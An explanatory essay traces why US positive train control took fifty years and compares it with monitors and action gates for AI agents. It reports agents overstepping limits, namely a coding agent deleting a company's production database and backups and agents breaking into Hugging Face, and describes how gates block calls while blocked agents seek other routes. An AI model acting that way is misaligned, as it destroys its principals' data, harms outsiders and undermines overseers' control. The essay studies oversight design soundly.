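# Systems that can stop a train or an AI agent: why positive train control took fifty years and what that suggests for AI monitors

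## What it means for a separate system to stop a train or an AI agent

Positive train control (PTC) is a family of systems in the United States that automatically slow or stop a train when the engineer (driver) fails to obey certain limits. Federal law has required PTC since 2008 on main lines with regular passenger service and on busy freight lines that carry gases poisonous to inhale. The law names four kinds of accident that a system must be designed to prevent, without prescribing a particular technology. The Congressional Research Service's *Positive Train Control (PTC)* (2018) quotes the list from the statute: collisions between trains, derailments from excess speed, trains entering a work zone without permission, and trains running through a switch left in the wrong position.

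PTC leaves the driving to the engineer and acts only when the train is about to break a limit. It is an example of an override layer, a separate system that can stop an operator's action when the action breaks a set limit. The operator can be a person or a machine. Companies that build AI agents, which are AI models that take actions as well as write answers, have begun to put override layers around them. Railroads adopted override layers earlier, but the process was slow. US accident investigators asked for a study of automatic control in 1970, and the railroads finished installing PTC in 2020.

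### How a train runs without PTC

Most American freight lines have a single track that trains use in both directions, with sidings where one train can wait while another passes. A dispatcher in a central office decides which train goes first. The dispatcher controls the trains mainly by issuing movement authorities, which give a train permission to occupy a stated stretch of track.

GAO's *Positive Train Control* (2013), a report by the audit office of Congress, describes two ways the authority reaches the engineer. On signalled lines, trackside signals divide the track into blocks, each normally occupied by only one train at a time. A signal at the entrance to each block shows whether the train may proceed. Because a heavy train needs a long distance to stop, the signal also shows the engineer what to expect at the next one. Other lines, which railroaders call "dark territory", have no signals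 and make up about 40% of the North American network by the Congressional Research Service's figure. There the dispatcher generally reads out the authority, called a track warrant, by radio.

Both methods inform the engineer but cannot apply the brakes, so a train keeps moving if its engineer misses a red light or misremembers a radioed limit. Railroad rules required other crew members to check on the engineer, but those checks also depended on people following rules. After a head-on collision at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator, wrote in *Collision of Trains N-48 and N-49 at Darien, Connecticut* (1970) that on this branch "the railroad relied only on employees' carrying out orders".

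Some lines had more protection. Devices that trip the brakes when an engineer fails to respond to a signal date from the early twentieth century, as do displays that repeat the signal inside the cab. Since 1947 federal rules have required one of these devices wherever trains run at 80 mph or more. Many railroads avoided the expense by limiting their trains to 79 mph. According to the Federal Transit Administration, the rule held speeds on the Chicago–Detroit route to 79 mph for more than six decades. On lines below the threshold the engineer could still be the only safeguard, as at Chatsworth, California, where a 2008 collision killed 25 people.

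### One intervention from start to finish

The seven largest freight railroads all chose the same PTC system, the Interoperable Electronic Train Management System (I-ETMS), which covers most of the required mileage. It has four parts: a computer on board the locomotive, trackside units that report the state of signals and switches, back-office servers that hold the track data and the dispatcher's instructions, and a communications network, mostly data radio, that links the other three. Suppose a freight train will meet a red signal partway through its trip.

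Before the train moves, the engineer logs in, selects the railroads whose track the trip will use, and confirms the train's makeup. The back office sends the onboard computer the train's movement authorities, permanent and temporary speed limits, and a track map showing the position of every signal. The computer checks that its software and data are current and fetches whatever is missing.

Once the train is moving, the computer locates it by matching satellite positions to the track map, and counts wheel turns when satellite reception drops out. Satellite positioning cannot reliably distinguish adjacent tracks, so the crew enters which track the train is on at the start of the trip. After that, the computer works out the track from switch positions that trackside units send by radio. The same units report whether the signal ahead shows stop, and that message can also travel through the back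 office as a fallback.

The computer now has the train's location and a point that the train must not pass. It continuously calculates a braking curve from the train's speed and weight and the slope of the track. The curve shows the highest speed, at each distance from that point, at which the train can still stop in time. As the train gets close to the curve, the screen in the cab warns the engineer. GAO notes that the law does not require this warning, though most railroads' systems give one. If the engineer brakes in response, the system does not intervene.

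If the engineer does nothing, the computer applies the brakes. Railroads call this a penalty brake. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Positive train control system* describes it as a service-level application, meaning ordinary braking. The system can escalate to emergency braking if the train would otherwise overrun, according to the same document. The engineer cannot cancel the penalty brake, and nobody can release the brakes until the train has come to a full stop.

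All of this happens before the train reaches the red signal. PTC brakes the train based on a prediction, before it has broken any rule, because waiting until it passed the signal would be too late to protect anyone beyond it.

The system can enforce only the limits it has received. While the railroads were still building I-ETMS, the Federal Transit Administration warned that a train might not receive the most recent temporary speed restriction, so dispatchers kept issuing those restrictions by voice as well. Engineers had to obey them whether or not they appeared on the screen. The system also relied on engineers to report that they had permission to enter a work zone, because the person in charge of the zone could not release the train directly. PTC would stop the train short of the zone unless the engineer pressed a key to confirm that this person had given permission over the radio.

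Other PTC systems reach the same result with different equipment. Amtrak, the national passenger railroad, uses one between Washington and Boston that locates trains by transponders fixed in the track. Almost all PTC systems are overlays, meaning the older signals and rules stay in force and trains can fall back on them if PTC fails. A railroad could instead have moved all signal information on board and removed the trackside signals, but railroads told GAO that an overlay gave them a better chance of meeting the legal deadline. Ronald Batory, who headed the regulator when the work was finished, said in the Federal Railroad Administration (2020) announcement that PTC "does not take the place of the men and women" who run the trains.

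### Where a check on an AI agent can sit

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions in software or the world. The model only produces text, but some of that text is a request for another program to do something, such as run a command, send a message or make a payment. These requests are known as tool calls. Software around the model carries out each call and returns the result, which the model uses to choose its next step.

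In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for rental businesses. The agent, Cursor running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task when it encountered a mismatch in its login credentials. According to TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'*, which draws on the account of the founder, Jer Crane, the agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume that held the company's live data. A single call to the cloud provider removed the database and its backups, as Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports, and the provider's interface required no confirmation. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Like an engineer in dark territory, the agent had no separate system to stop its mistake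 from taking effect.

A monitor is a program, rule set or second model that examines an agent's actions. What it can prevent depends heavily on where it is placed.

An action gate is a monitor that must allow a tool call before the call can run. At PocketOS, a gate would have held the deletion request before it reached the cloud provider, though it would still have needed to recognise the request as dangerous. Anthropic sells such a gate with its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes a classifier (a model trained to sort inputs into categories) that checks each call before it runs for destructive actions such as mass file deletion. Inside Anthropic, the gate stopped an agent that was about to kill processes across roughly two thousand units of running software and had queued deletions that would have wrecked training jobs on hundreds of chips.

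Before the gate was introduced, Claude Code asked users to approve every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of these requests. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so that figure alone shows little about how carefully users checked them. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one ordinary request with a plainly dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the gate blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic was testing its own product, and people in a test environment have less reason to be careful than people guarding their own code, but the set-up is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. The gate still let through about one dangerous command in nine, and Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

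A monitor can also watch the agent work and interrupt it, without approving each call in advance. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor the company built for long-running agents. It follows the whole session and looks for signs that the agent is getting around a restriction. It can pause the session and alert the user, who can resume the work if the alarm was false. Watching the whole session helps when each step looks harmless alone but the sequence does not. However, interrupting an agent cannot undo the calls it has already run. At PocketOS, a single call did all the damage, so pausing the agent afterward would not have prevented any of it.

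*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes an earlier OpenAI system that examined sessions after they ended and passed suspicious ones to human reviewers. Like an accident investigation, this kind of review can lead to better rules and better agents. But it cannot stop anything, so it is not an override layer, unlike action gates and monitors that can interrupt an agent.

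PTC falls somewhere between a gate and an interrupting monitor. It watches and interrupts, since the engineer can open the throttle without the computer's permission. But it also steps in before the forbidden thing happens, as a gate does, and it can do so because a train's motion is easy to project a mile or two ahead. A delete command gives no such warning, and the data may be gone a moment after the call. For actions that nobody can undo, a gate is therefore the closer equivalent of PTC, even though an interrupting monitor looks more like it.

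The two also differ in what follows an intervention. A penalty brake leaves the train standing, but when Claude Code's gate blocks a call, the agent keeps running and usually looks for another way to do the job. The software goes back to asking the user for approval only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Letting the agent continue saves a good deal of wasted work when the block was a false stop, an intervention against a safe action. It also gives an agent pursuing a harmful course several more attempts.

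### From the first recommendation to the last mile

The Darien collision happened in August 1969. In October 1970 the NTSB recommended that the Federal Railroad Administration, the safety regulator, "study the feasibility of requiring a form of automatic train control" at places where passenger trains have to meet other trains. Congress made PTC compulsory in October 2008, with a deadline at the end of 2015. It later moved the deadline to the end of 2018 and allowed railroads that met certain conditions until the end of 2020. On 29 December 2020 the regulator announced that PTC was working on all 57,536 route miles where the law required it.

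Those fifty years contain two separate delays. For the first 38, from the recommendation to the law, there was no general mandate, and most railroads had little reason to buy PTC. As late as 2004, the regulator's own analysis found that PTC's costs exceeded its direct safety benefits. The law then required the railroads to build it, but building it took another 12 years. Although the railroads were spending billions of dollars, many of the parts did not yet exist. In 2013, GAO found that they were still developing, integrating and installing more than 20 major components.

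AI developers have moved far faster on the second task, at least within their own products. Anthropic released its action gate as a preview in March 2026 and began making it the default for most individual and small-team users in August. But Anthropic controls both the agent and the gate and can send out a new version overnight, while PTC had to work on the locomotives and track of 41 railroads, many of which run trains over one another's lines.

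## Getting the decision to build: costs, benefits and accidents

Money was the main reason for the 38 years without a general mandate. The regulator repeatedly found that automatic train control would cost far more than the accidents it would prevent, and for part of that period many railroads could not have paid for it anyway. Yet the federal government had ordered automatic stopping devices as early as 1922.

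### The orders of 1922 and 1947

Congress gave the Interstate Commerce Commission, which then regulated the railroads, the power to require such devices in 1920. Two years later the commission ordered 49 railroads to install them on about 5,000 miles of track, according to the Congressional Research Service. It picked large companies, with operating revenues of $25 million a year. *Train Control Ordered on 92 Roads* reported at the time that a second order, in January 1924, added 45 railroads and required 47 of the original group to equip another stretch of line. One railroad, the Delaware & Hudson, sued, and a federal court upheld the order in 1925.

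The commission's next big order, in 1947, set the 80 mph threshold. According to the commission's figures, printed in *Signaling Order Issued by ICC* in that July's *Railway Signaling*, passenger trains were running at 80 mph or more on about 33,000 miles of track, and only 6,600 of those miles had automatic stops, train control or signals inside the cab. Most of the rest already had ordinary automatic signals. Railroads estimated that adding a basic form of train control to such lines would cost $400 to $700 a mile, plus at least $2,000 for each locomotive. At those prices, the trackside equipment for some 25,000 miles would have cost $10 million to $18 million. The commission pointed out that a railroad could escape the order by running its trains more slowly, which is how the 79 mph limits came about.

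Railroads even removed many of the devices they had already installed. According to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Positive Train Control Systems* (2010), the text of its rule on PTC, the commission allowed these removals as passenger traffic declined after the Second World War. The systems were expensive to maintain, and the railroads were losing revenue to the new interstate highways while the government still controlled their rates. When the regulator reviewed its signal rules in 1983, it found no compelling reason to raise or lower the 80 mph threshold.

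### Darien and the request for a study

The branch line at Darien had no automatic signals. On the evening of 20 August 1969, a dispatcher ordered a three-car commuter train from Stamford to pull into a siding and let a nine-car train pass in the other direction. The engineer continued on the main track at about 30 mph. The trains came into view of each other 553 feet apart, roughly six seconds before they hit. Investigators found both copies of the order in the engineer's back pocket.

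The NTSB counted four dead and about 43 injured passengers. Other accounts differ; the Los Angeles Times' *The U.S. finally has a system to prevent deadly rail accidents*, for example, gives five deaths. The toll could have been much worse, because the collision destroyed almost half of the Stamford train's front car, which the conductor had closed because there were too few passengers to fill it.

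The investigators wanted their study done only if Congress first gave the regulator more authority. *PTC's 50th Anniversary?*, a magazine column by the retired railroad operations manager David Schanoes, reports the regulator's reply. Its researchers favoured a hybrid of existing and proposed equipment, but because of the cost and the amount of installation, "it does not appear possible at this time". Another Schanoes column, *Congratulations, NTSB!*, dates the reply to 1972. The NTSB then closed the recommendation and classed the regulator's response as acceptable.

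Schanoes uses this history to attack the NTSB's later statements that it had been calling for PTC for 50 years. The criticism is fair for 1970, but the NTSB later became more demanding. After a 1986 collision between a commuter train and a freight train injured 153 people, it asked the regulator to require systems that keep trains apart. In 1990 it put the idea on its first list of most wanted safety improvements. After eleven people died in a 1996 collision at Silver Spring, Maryland, it called for such systems on all track used by commuter and intercity passenger trains.

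In the 1970s the railroads had a good excuse for not building positive train control. Much of the industry was close to collapse, with bankruptcies, forced mergers and abandoned lines, and it could not afford a new project costing billions. The excuse weakened after 1980, when Congress let railroads set most of their own prices and drop unprofitable routes. By the late 1990s the big freight companies were financially stable and about to enter one of their most profitable periods.

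### Why Burlington Northern switched off a working system

Burlington Northern built something very close to PTC in the 1980s. Its chief executive, Richard Bressler, had been reading about new aircraft electronics while travelling on the company plane, and he hired Steve Ditmeyer from the federal regulator to find out what they could do for trains. This led to the Advanced Railroad Electronics System (ARES), which used satellite positioning and radio links to locate trains and could stop one that exceeded its authority. This account comes from Dodge's article in the trade publication *Design News*, which is based largely on Ditmeyer's recollections.

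Burlington Northern began running a prototype of ARES on 250 miles of track in northern Minnesota in 1987. At a demonstration for the press, an executive told an engineer to drive through a red signal. The engineer refused until someone senior gave the order in front of witnesses. ARES then stopped the train before it reached the signal. When the engineer tried to creep forward, ARES stopped the train again after about ten feet.

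The company considered the prototype a success by 1989 and studied a much larger installation, which would cover 2,700 miles of track and 540 locomotives, mainly on the route between Minneapolis and Seattle, for $350 million. Amtrak agreed to equip its own trains on the line. But Burlington Northern was paying off debt, and its executives suspected that the estimate was too low. They could see that ARES would let them run more trains safely, but they couldn't tell how much money those trains would bring in. Gerald Grinstein, who had succeeded Bressler, also worried about adopting ARES alone while other railroads worked on a competing system. The prototype stopped operating in 1993.

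GAO attributes the decision to cost and a lack of technical maturity. Ditmeyer says the prototype worked consistently for five years and blames the change of chief executive. Both accounts could be true, since equipment can work well on 250 miles of one company's track and still be far from ready for a national network. The successful trial did not persuade the company to pay for the full system. Burlington Northern's next attempt, a joint project with Union Pacific that began in 1994, also ended because of cost and technical immaturity.

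The regulator mostly tried to encourage railroads rather than compel them. It spent about $40 million on prototypes and wrote a rule in 2005 meant to make voluntary systems easier to approve. In one case, it ordered Amtrak in 1998 to install a new system on parts of the line between Washington and Boston because faster trains were coming. BNSF, Burlington Northern's successor, started on a new design in 2003 and got approval in 2006 to use it on 35 sections of its network. The voluntary approach was producing some results by 2008. Grady Cothen, a senior safety official at the regulator, told the Los Angeles Times that the major railroads were willing to experiment but "didn't have a commitment to implement".

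### Working out whether PTC was worth it

Since the Reagan administration, presidents have required federal agencies to compare the costs and benefits of major rules. The main benefit of PTC was fewer deaths, so the comparison depended on how many deaths it would prevent and the dollar value of preventing each one. In the mid-1990s, a study by the regulator found that automatic controls could prevent roughly seven deaths a year. The government's standard value for preventing one death was just under $10 million in 2020. The industry puts the final cost of building PTC at about $14 billion.

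Preventing seven deaths a year, valued at $10 million each, would be worth $70 million a year, or $1.4 billion over 20 years. That is a tenth of PTC's construction cost, before maintenance. To break even on lives alone, PTC would have had to save 70 people a year. GAO counted about ten deaths a year from train accidents of all kinds between 2003 and 2012, excluding people hit at road crossings or while trespassing.

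The estimate of seven deaths fits the investigators' own records. NTSB's *Testimony on Amtrak*, given to Congress in 2019, said that in 50 years the agency had investigated more than 150 accidents that PTC could have prevented. Those accidents killed almost 300 people, or about six a year. NTSB (2021) later gave the final number of accidents as 154. Schanoes objects that PTC could not have prevented the early accidents on the list, because civilian satellite positioning was not readily available until the 1990s. This is a reasonable point about blame, but it does not affect the calculation, which only requires knowing how often such accidents kill people.

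The regulator's official analysis of its 2010 rule was more complete. It counted the benefits of avoiding injuries, property damage, environmental clean-up, evacuations and delays, and it included maintenance in the costs. It also discounted future amounts, counting a dollar in later years as worth less than a dollar today. GAO's *Department of Transportation, Federal Railroad Administration* (2010) gives the 20-year totals at two discount rates.

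| | 3% discount rate | 7% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Costs | $13.2 billion | $9.5 billion |
| Safety benefits | $674 million | $440 million |
| Cost for each $1 of benefit | about $20 | about $22 |

These results are even worse for PTC than the rough calculation, which used a recent value for a life and did not discount anything. They are also less exact than they look. GAO reviewed the analysis in 2013 and found that much of the data came from a report about ten years old. It also could not reproduce some of the computations. The regulator had tested how higher or lower costs would change its result but had not done the same for safety benefits. Its officials said the gap between costs and benefits was too wide for this to matter. GAO had little confidence in the precise figures but agreed that costs probably exceeded benefits, since the estimate of benefits would have to be about twenty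 times too low to reverse the result.

#### Adding a rare disaster

An average of seven deaths a year could miss the worst accidents, which are too rare to appear reliably in a few years of data. The Chatsworth collision killed 25 people, a loss of $250 million at the same value per life. If the average left out one such collision every ten years, including them would raise the 20-year benefit from $1.4 billion to $1.9 billion. It would take about 50 extra collisions of that size to reach $14 billion.

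A single catastrophe could also close the gap between PTC's benefits and its cost, but it would have to kill about 1,260 people. The most plausible candidate is a release of poisonous gas in a city. In 2005, in the small town of Graniteville, South Carolina, a train carrying chlorine ran through a switch left in the wrong position and hit a parked train. Nine people died and 5,400 had to leave their homes. A one-in-ten chance over 20 years of a release that killed 1,260 people would have an expected cost of $1.26 billion. Adding that to PTC's benefits would nearly double them but still leave them far below its cost.

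#### Adding savings for the railroads

Business savings had a better chance of closing the remaining gap of $12.6 billion. To do so, PTC would have had to save the railroads about $630 million a year. Supporters expected the savings to come mainly from track capacity and fuel. Dispatchers who know exactly where each train is can fit more trains onto the same track, and software with better data on the route ahead can save fuel. One freight railroad told GAO that its existing software already cut fuel use by 4% to 6%, and that linking it to PTC might save another 1% to 2%.

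The regulator's 2004 study did find large public benefits once it counted effects like these. But the regulator called the assumptions behind that result "highly controversial", and it left business savings out of the main analysis of the 2010 rule. The railroads argued that they could get the same savings from other technology. If so, the savings do not count in favour of PTC.

The choice to overlay PTC on the old signals weakened the economic case further. An appendix to the regulator's analysis estimated the savings from a system that replaced those signals, but GAO saw no evidence that railroads would build one. Schanoes argues that keeping the old signals has effectively cancelled out the business benefits. Railroad managers have since become more hopeful. An executive at BNSF told the Los Angeles Times that PTC had given the company "fundamental building blocks" for automating its operations.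 Those savings may turn out to be large, but nobody could show that in 2008.

### The case for waiting, and the answers to it

The regulator also worried that a mandate could cause deaths elsewhere, so its position was not simply a favour to the industry. Government economists warned in the 1990s that PTC might raise commuter fares and push passengers into cars, where they would be more likely to die. In 1998 the regulator gave a similar reason when it answered the investigators' request for a mandate, saying it did not want to cause service cuts that would move people to "less safe forms of transportation".

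Railways were also getting safer without PTC. GAO reports that the accident rate had fallen markedly since 1980. The Federal Railroad Administration credits tighter enforcement of operating rules, limits on alcohol and drugs, and certification of engineers, among other measures. These measures cost much less than PTC and left fewer accidents for it to prevent. Opponents of a mandate added that the money would save more lives if spent on road crossings. Crossing accidents and trespassing together account for about 95% of rail deaths.

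The argument about crossings assumes that the railroads would have spent the money there. Sarah Feinberg, who took over the regulator in 2015, did not believe they would have, and described them to the Los Angeles Times as an industry "that was always pushing back" on safety. Unless someone could make the railroads spend billions of dollars on crossings, the alternative to PTC was probably a much smaller safety budget. Other critics rejected cost-benefit analysis itself, either because they objected to putting a price on a life or because they thought it made subjective judgements look more precise than they were.

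The railroads said they did not oppose the technology. Mike Rush of the Association of American Railroads, the industry's lobby group, said they would have preferred to develop PTC "at our own pace" and would eventually have covered the country. BNSF's work before 2008 makes that believable for at least one company. More time would probably also have made PTC cheaper. Under Congress's deadline, some railroads took locomotives out of service twice, once to start fitting equipment and again when the software was ready. But Rush conceded that the voluntary route would have taken longer, and the railroads had no date for finishing.

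### Chatsworth

Officials at the regulator had long expected that nothing would happen until there was a very serious accident in a big city. On 12 September 2008, a commuter train left Chatsworth station in Los Angeles, passed a red signal while its engineer was texting, and hit a Union Pacific freight train head-on. The collision killed 25 people and injured more than 100. The line had no automatic stop or cab signals, reportedly in part because of the cost of fitting them to the freight locomotives that shared it.

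President George W. Bush signed the law requiring PTC 34 days after the collision. Congress could move that fast because most of the legislative work was already done. In 2007 the House had passed a bill, prompted partly by the Graniteville accident, that would have required PTC in certain circumstances. The bill then stalled in the Senate because the industry opposed it, as did commuter railroads that feared for their budgets. According to Rush, proposals for a mandate "weren't going anywhere" before the collision. The danger and the solution were already known, but the collision made a delay that few people had noticed very hard to defend.

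Congress required PTC regardless of the regulator's cost-benefit calculations, which it did not dispute either. In an amendment to its rule, the Federal Railroad Administration (2010) described the law as a decision that safety warranted mandatory PTC "despite the implementation costs". Amtrak soon asked the regulator to exempt lightly used passenger lines where PTC would bring little benefit, warning that the expense could end services in a dozen states and take money from track repairs. The regulator allowed some exceptions, but said the law did not direct it to return to ordinary cost-benefit tests for scheduled passenger trains.

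Cost-benefit analysis still had some influence on the details. Cass Sunstein, who oversaw regulation for President Barack Obama, criticised the law for requiring a system whose costs exceeded its benefits, and supported narrower rules. In 2012 a change to the regulator's rule removed about 10,000 miles of track from the requirement. The regulator calculated that the money saved on those lines was worth more than the added risk.

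Freight railroads largely paid for their own equipment. Commuter lines, which depend on fares and public money, got much of their help from the federal government, which had contributed $3.4 billion by 2020. The economists were right that the expected number of lives saved did not justify spending on this scale, given the dollar value the government usually assigns to a life. But their method does not account for people reacting differently to 25 deaths in one preventable collision than to 25 deaths spread over several years, and an elected Congress responded to the collision.

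### The same decision for AI agents

A monitor for an AI agent is much cheaper to start than PTC, because a company can add it in software without equipping thousands of locomotives. Most of the cost comes from running it. If an action gate relies on a second AI model, every check uses computing power and makes the agent wait. A company can reduce both by checking only the riskier tool calls. It can also let the monitor watch without delaying the agent, but this gives weaker protection.

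Who pays for the monitor matters as much as the price. When an agent deleted PocketOS's database, the company that had chosen to use the agent suffered the loss. A company in that position has a direct reason to buy protection. In July 2026, by contrast, agents run by OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Hugging Face had no way to put a monitor on another company's agents, just as a town beside a railway line that carries chlorine is exposed to the risk but has no say over the trains' brakes. A developer that compares only its own costs and losses will tend to spend too little on preventing harm to others.

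A calculation like the regulator's would also be harder for agents. Railroad analysts had decades of similar accidents to count, while agents have a short record and change so quickly that last year's failures may be a poor guide to next year's. Much of the concern about agents is about rare and very large disasters, which the regulator never properly estimated for PTC. This omission hardly mattered for trains, because costs far exceeded benefits even with a generous allowance for such disasters, but the assumed chance of a disaster could determine the result for agents.

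In November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the break-in. A successful suit could make developers bear more of the harm their agents do to outsiders, which would give them a reason to pay for better monitors. It would still be weaker than the 2008 law, which specified what every covered railroad's system had to prevent and set a deadline. The break-in has clearly led to litigation, but it is less clear that it has so far created a duty to install anything.

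State laws on advanced AI mostly regulate what developers must disclose. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. The state can penalise a developer that breaks its published commitments, including a promise to use a monitor, but the law does not require developers to make that promise. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also centre on published plans and incident reports, and Illinois adds independent audits. California came closer to a stopping requirement in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to shut them down completely, but the governor vetoed it.

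Under the European Union's AI Act, makers of high-risk systems must design them so that a person can interrupt them with a stop button or something similar. The Act's high-risk class includes some systems used in hiring and critical infrastructure, but usually not general coding agents. The requirement also depends on a person noticing the problem in time, whereas PTC brakes the train if the engineer fails to.

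## Choosing which dangers the system must prevent

The United States Code's *Implementation of positive train control systems* (2008) defines PTC by the four kinds of accident it must prevent. Each involves a limit that a computer can compare with the train's position and speed, such as the end of a movement authority, the permitted speed on a curve, the edge of a work zone or a switch set against the train.

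The computer depends on people to set those limits correctly. In May 2013, a trainee controller at Metro-North, a commuter railroad serving New York City, apparently removed the blocks that kept trains away from a track crew in West Haven, Connecticut, without telling the crew. A train came through at 70 mph and killed one of the workers, according to a Federal Railroad Administration (2013) emergency order. PTC would probably not have helped if it had taken its limits from the same control office, because the office's system no longer showed the track as blocked.

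### What the law leaves out

PTC does not prevent most deaths on American railroads. The Congressional Research Service counts 7,695 deaths over ten years, including 4,458 trespassers and 2,838 people at road crossings. Only 181 were railroad workers and 75 were passengers, and not all of the passengers died in collisions or derailments.

The railroads could have built some protection for crossings into PTC, using sensors to detect a faulty gate or a stalled car so that the system could brake the approaching train. The Congressional Research Service thinks this might save more lives than preventing train collisions alone. Congress asked only for a study of the idea once PTC was running. Because a large freight train can need several miles to stop, sensors could help someone whose car had been stuck for several minutes, but not someone who drove around the gate just ahead of the train.

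PTC also covers a small share of the accidents that involve only trains. About 2,000 collisions and derailments happen each year, mostly in rail yards, and the Congressional Research Service expects PTC to prevent fewer than 2% of them. Most of the rest are less severe, but eleven days before the death in West Haven, a Metro-North train derailed at Bridgeport, Connecticut, where investigators found broken joints in the rail. It stopped in the path of trains on the next track, and one hit it about 20 seconds later. More than 50 people went to hospital. Although this was a collision between trains, PTC does not inspect rails, and 20 seconds is very little time to stop a train.

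Federal rules exempt some passenger terminals from PTC where trains run at 20 mph or less. In 2016 a New Jersey Transit train ran past the end of the track at Hoboken after its engineer apparently fell asleep for a moment. The crash killed one person and injured more than 100. The NTSB accepted that PTC is poorly suited to terminals, because stopping distances are short and trains in tunnels cannot receive satellite signals. It asked the regulator to look at other technologies. PTC also relies on crews to see and avoid some collisions at restricted speed.

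Congress chose to target accidents that a known technology could prevent, rather than those that killed the most people. Evans (2013), in *The economics of railway safety*, describes the usual argument that leaving out a device that can remove a known risk means accepting preventable deaths. The argument is especially persuasive when the victims are passengers who did nothing wrong. Evans objects that it ignores how small the risk may be and how much the device costs.

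Public opinion offers less support for this choice than the reaction to Chatsworth might suggest. Evans reviews three British research projects on how people value safety, and none found grounds for valuing a life lost in a large accident more highly than one lost in a small accident. One project covered the period after a serious train collision in London, and people still valued preventing a death on the railway about as much as preventing one on the road.

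### Requiring a result instead of a device

Letting the railroads choose their own equipment suited them because they had very different starting points. Amtrak could keep extending its transponder system, while the freight railroads could use satellite positioning across long stretches of remote track. Letting them choose also meant nobody had to change the law when better equipment came along.

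Congress instructed the regulator to define the required functions in detail and to certify every system before a railroad put it into service. Each railroad had 18 months to submit a plan, and the regulator had 90 days to approve or reject it. Because neighbouring railroads could choose different equipment, Congress also required their systems to work together.

The definition made PTC close to all-or-nothing. A railroad that quickly added automatic stops at red signals would have prevented some collisions, but it would still have had to build a system that did everything else on the list. Congress told railroads to start with their riskier lines where practical, but it set no earlier deadline for simpler protection.

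Older federal rules, such as the 1947 order, listed acceptable devices rather than the dangers a system had to prevent. Compliance with such a rule is easier to check, but a railroad can have a listed device and still lack protection against a serious danger.

### The curve that Metro-North's system ignored

On the morning of 1 December 2013, a Metro-North train with about 115 passengers was heading for Manhattan. After more than two years of late shifts, the engineer had switched to early mornings less than two weeks before. The engineer also had undiagnosed severe sleep apnea, a condition that disrupts sleep. With the throttle fully open, the train reached 82 mph on a straight stretch with a 70 mph limit. It then entered a curve in the Bronx with a 30 mph limit, and every car left the track. Four people died and at least 61 were injured, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's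 *Metro-North Railroad Derailment* (2014), which concluded that the engineer had fallen asleep.

Metro-North already had a system that could brake its trains automatically. It was meant to keep trains apart, so it would slow a train that disobeyed a signal but not one going too fast for a curve with clear track ahead. In its emergency order, the regulator pointed out that other railroads had programmed similar systems to enforce speed limits on curves.

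Metro-North fixed the problem at that curve in about a week, while its crews were repairing the track. Metro Magazine's *FRA issues emergency order to Metro-North following crash* (2013) reports that the railroad planned to do the same at four other sharp curves by March and at five movable bridges by September. It also planned to lower the speed limit at 26 places to eliminate sudden large drops in the limit. The regulator required a second qualified employee in the cab at the remaining danger points until the work was finished.

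The NTSB correctly listed the absence of PTC as a contributing cause, but a much smaller change, which Metro-North could have made years earlier, would also have prevented the derailment. The obstacle at this curve was the railroad's idea of what its system was for, not a lack of equipment.

Amtrak left a similar gap in Philadelphia. In May 2015, one of its trains entered a 50 mph curve at about 106 mph and derailed, killing eight passengers. Amtrak had decided, based on a risk analysis, that this stretch did not need the protection. The Federal Railroad Administration noted the similarity to the Metro-North accident 17 months earlier. Amtrak changed the signal code at the curve before restarting service, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation.

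### Britain's cheaper system

Britain chose a partial system. After three serious accidents in 1988 and 1989, the national operator, British Rail, tested full automatic train protection (ATP), which supervises a train's speed continuously, on two routes. The equipment worked, but in March 1995 the transport minister, Brian Mawhinney, told Parliament that the costs of installing it everywhere far outweighed the benefits. The accidents that ATP would prevent accounted for about 3% of railway deaths and injuries, not counting trespassers and suicides, according to the official record of Parliament (Hansard, 1995).

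The minister asked the railway to look for cheaper measures. One was a switch that reminded drivers to check the signal before leaving a station. The switch alone might provide up to a quarter of ATP's benefits. The most important measure was the Train Protection and Warning System (TPWS), which checks trains only at selected places.

TPWS uses pairs of radio loops between the rails. When a train passes over the first loop before a red signal, a timer starts on board. If the train reaches the second loop before the timer runs out, it is going too fast and the brakes come on for at least a minute. With loops 20 metres apart and a one-second timer, the system would brake any train going faster than about 45 mph. Another pair of loops at the signal stops any train that passes it at red. According to Rail Engineer's *TPWS a retrospective*, research suggested that braking a train about 300 metres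 before the signal would avoid around 70% of the harm from accidents caused by passing red signals, even though some trains would still pass the signal.

Regulations in 1999 required train protection at signals guarding junctions on passenger lines, at the ends of passenger tracks, and at some large drops in the speed limit. All trains already had a warning device connected to the brakes. Engineers designed the TPWS unit to fit into the same space, and they could equip a train in one night shift. Railway companies finished the installation in December 2003, about four and a half years after the regulations. Network Rail's *STEP CHANGE IN SAFETY DELIVERED ON TIME AND UNDER BUDGET* (2003) reports that the work covered more than 12,000 signals and over 6,000 trains and stayed within its £500 million budget.

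That budget was more than three times the government's first estimate of £130–155 million (Hansard, 2000). Full ATP would have cost about four times as much as TPWS, at about £2 billion by the industry's estimate at the time. The industry expected TPWS to remove over 80% of the risk that ATP would have removed (Hansard, 2002).

Even so, the safety benefits of TPWS were worth far less than its cost. Evans estimates that it produced 18 pence of safety benefits for every pound spent, compared with 12 pence for the broader ATP system as British Rail costed it in 1994. (The equivalent for PTC is 5 cents for every dollar.) The British government required TPWS anyway, as Congress did with PTC.

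*Command, controlling and signalling*, a guide from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road, estimates that TPWS removed about 85% of the risk from trains passing red signals on the main lines. Nobody has died in such an accident there since the regulations came into force. Railway Gazette reported a lower estimate of 60%, but that figure also covers speeding and collisions at the end of the track. Rail Engineer attributes part of the improvement to more cautious driving and better signal layouts.

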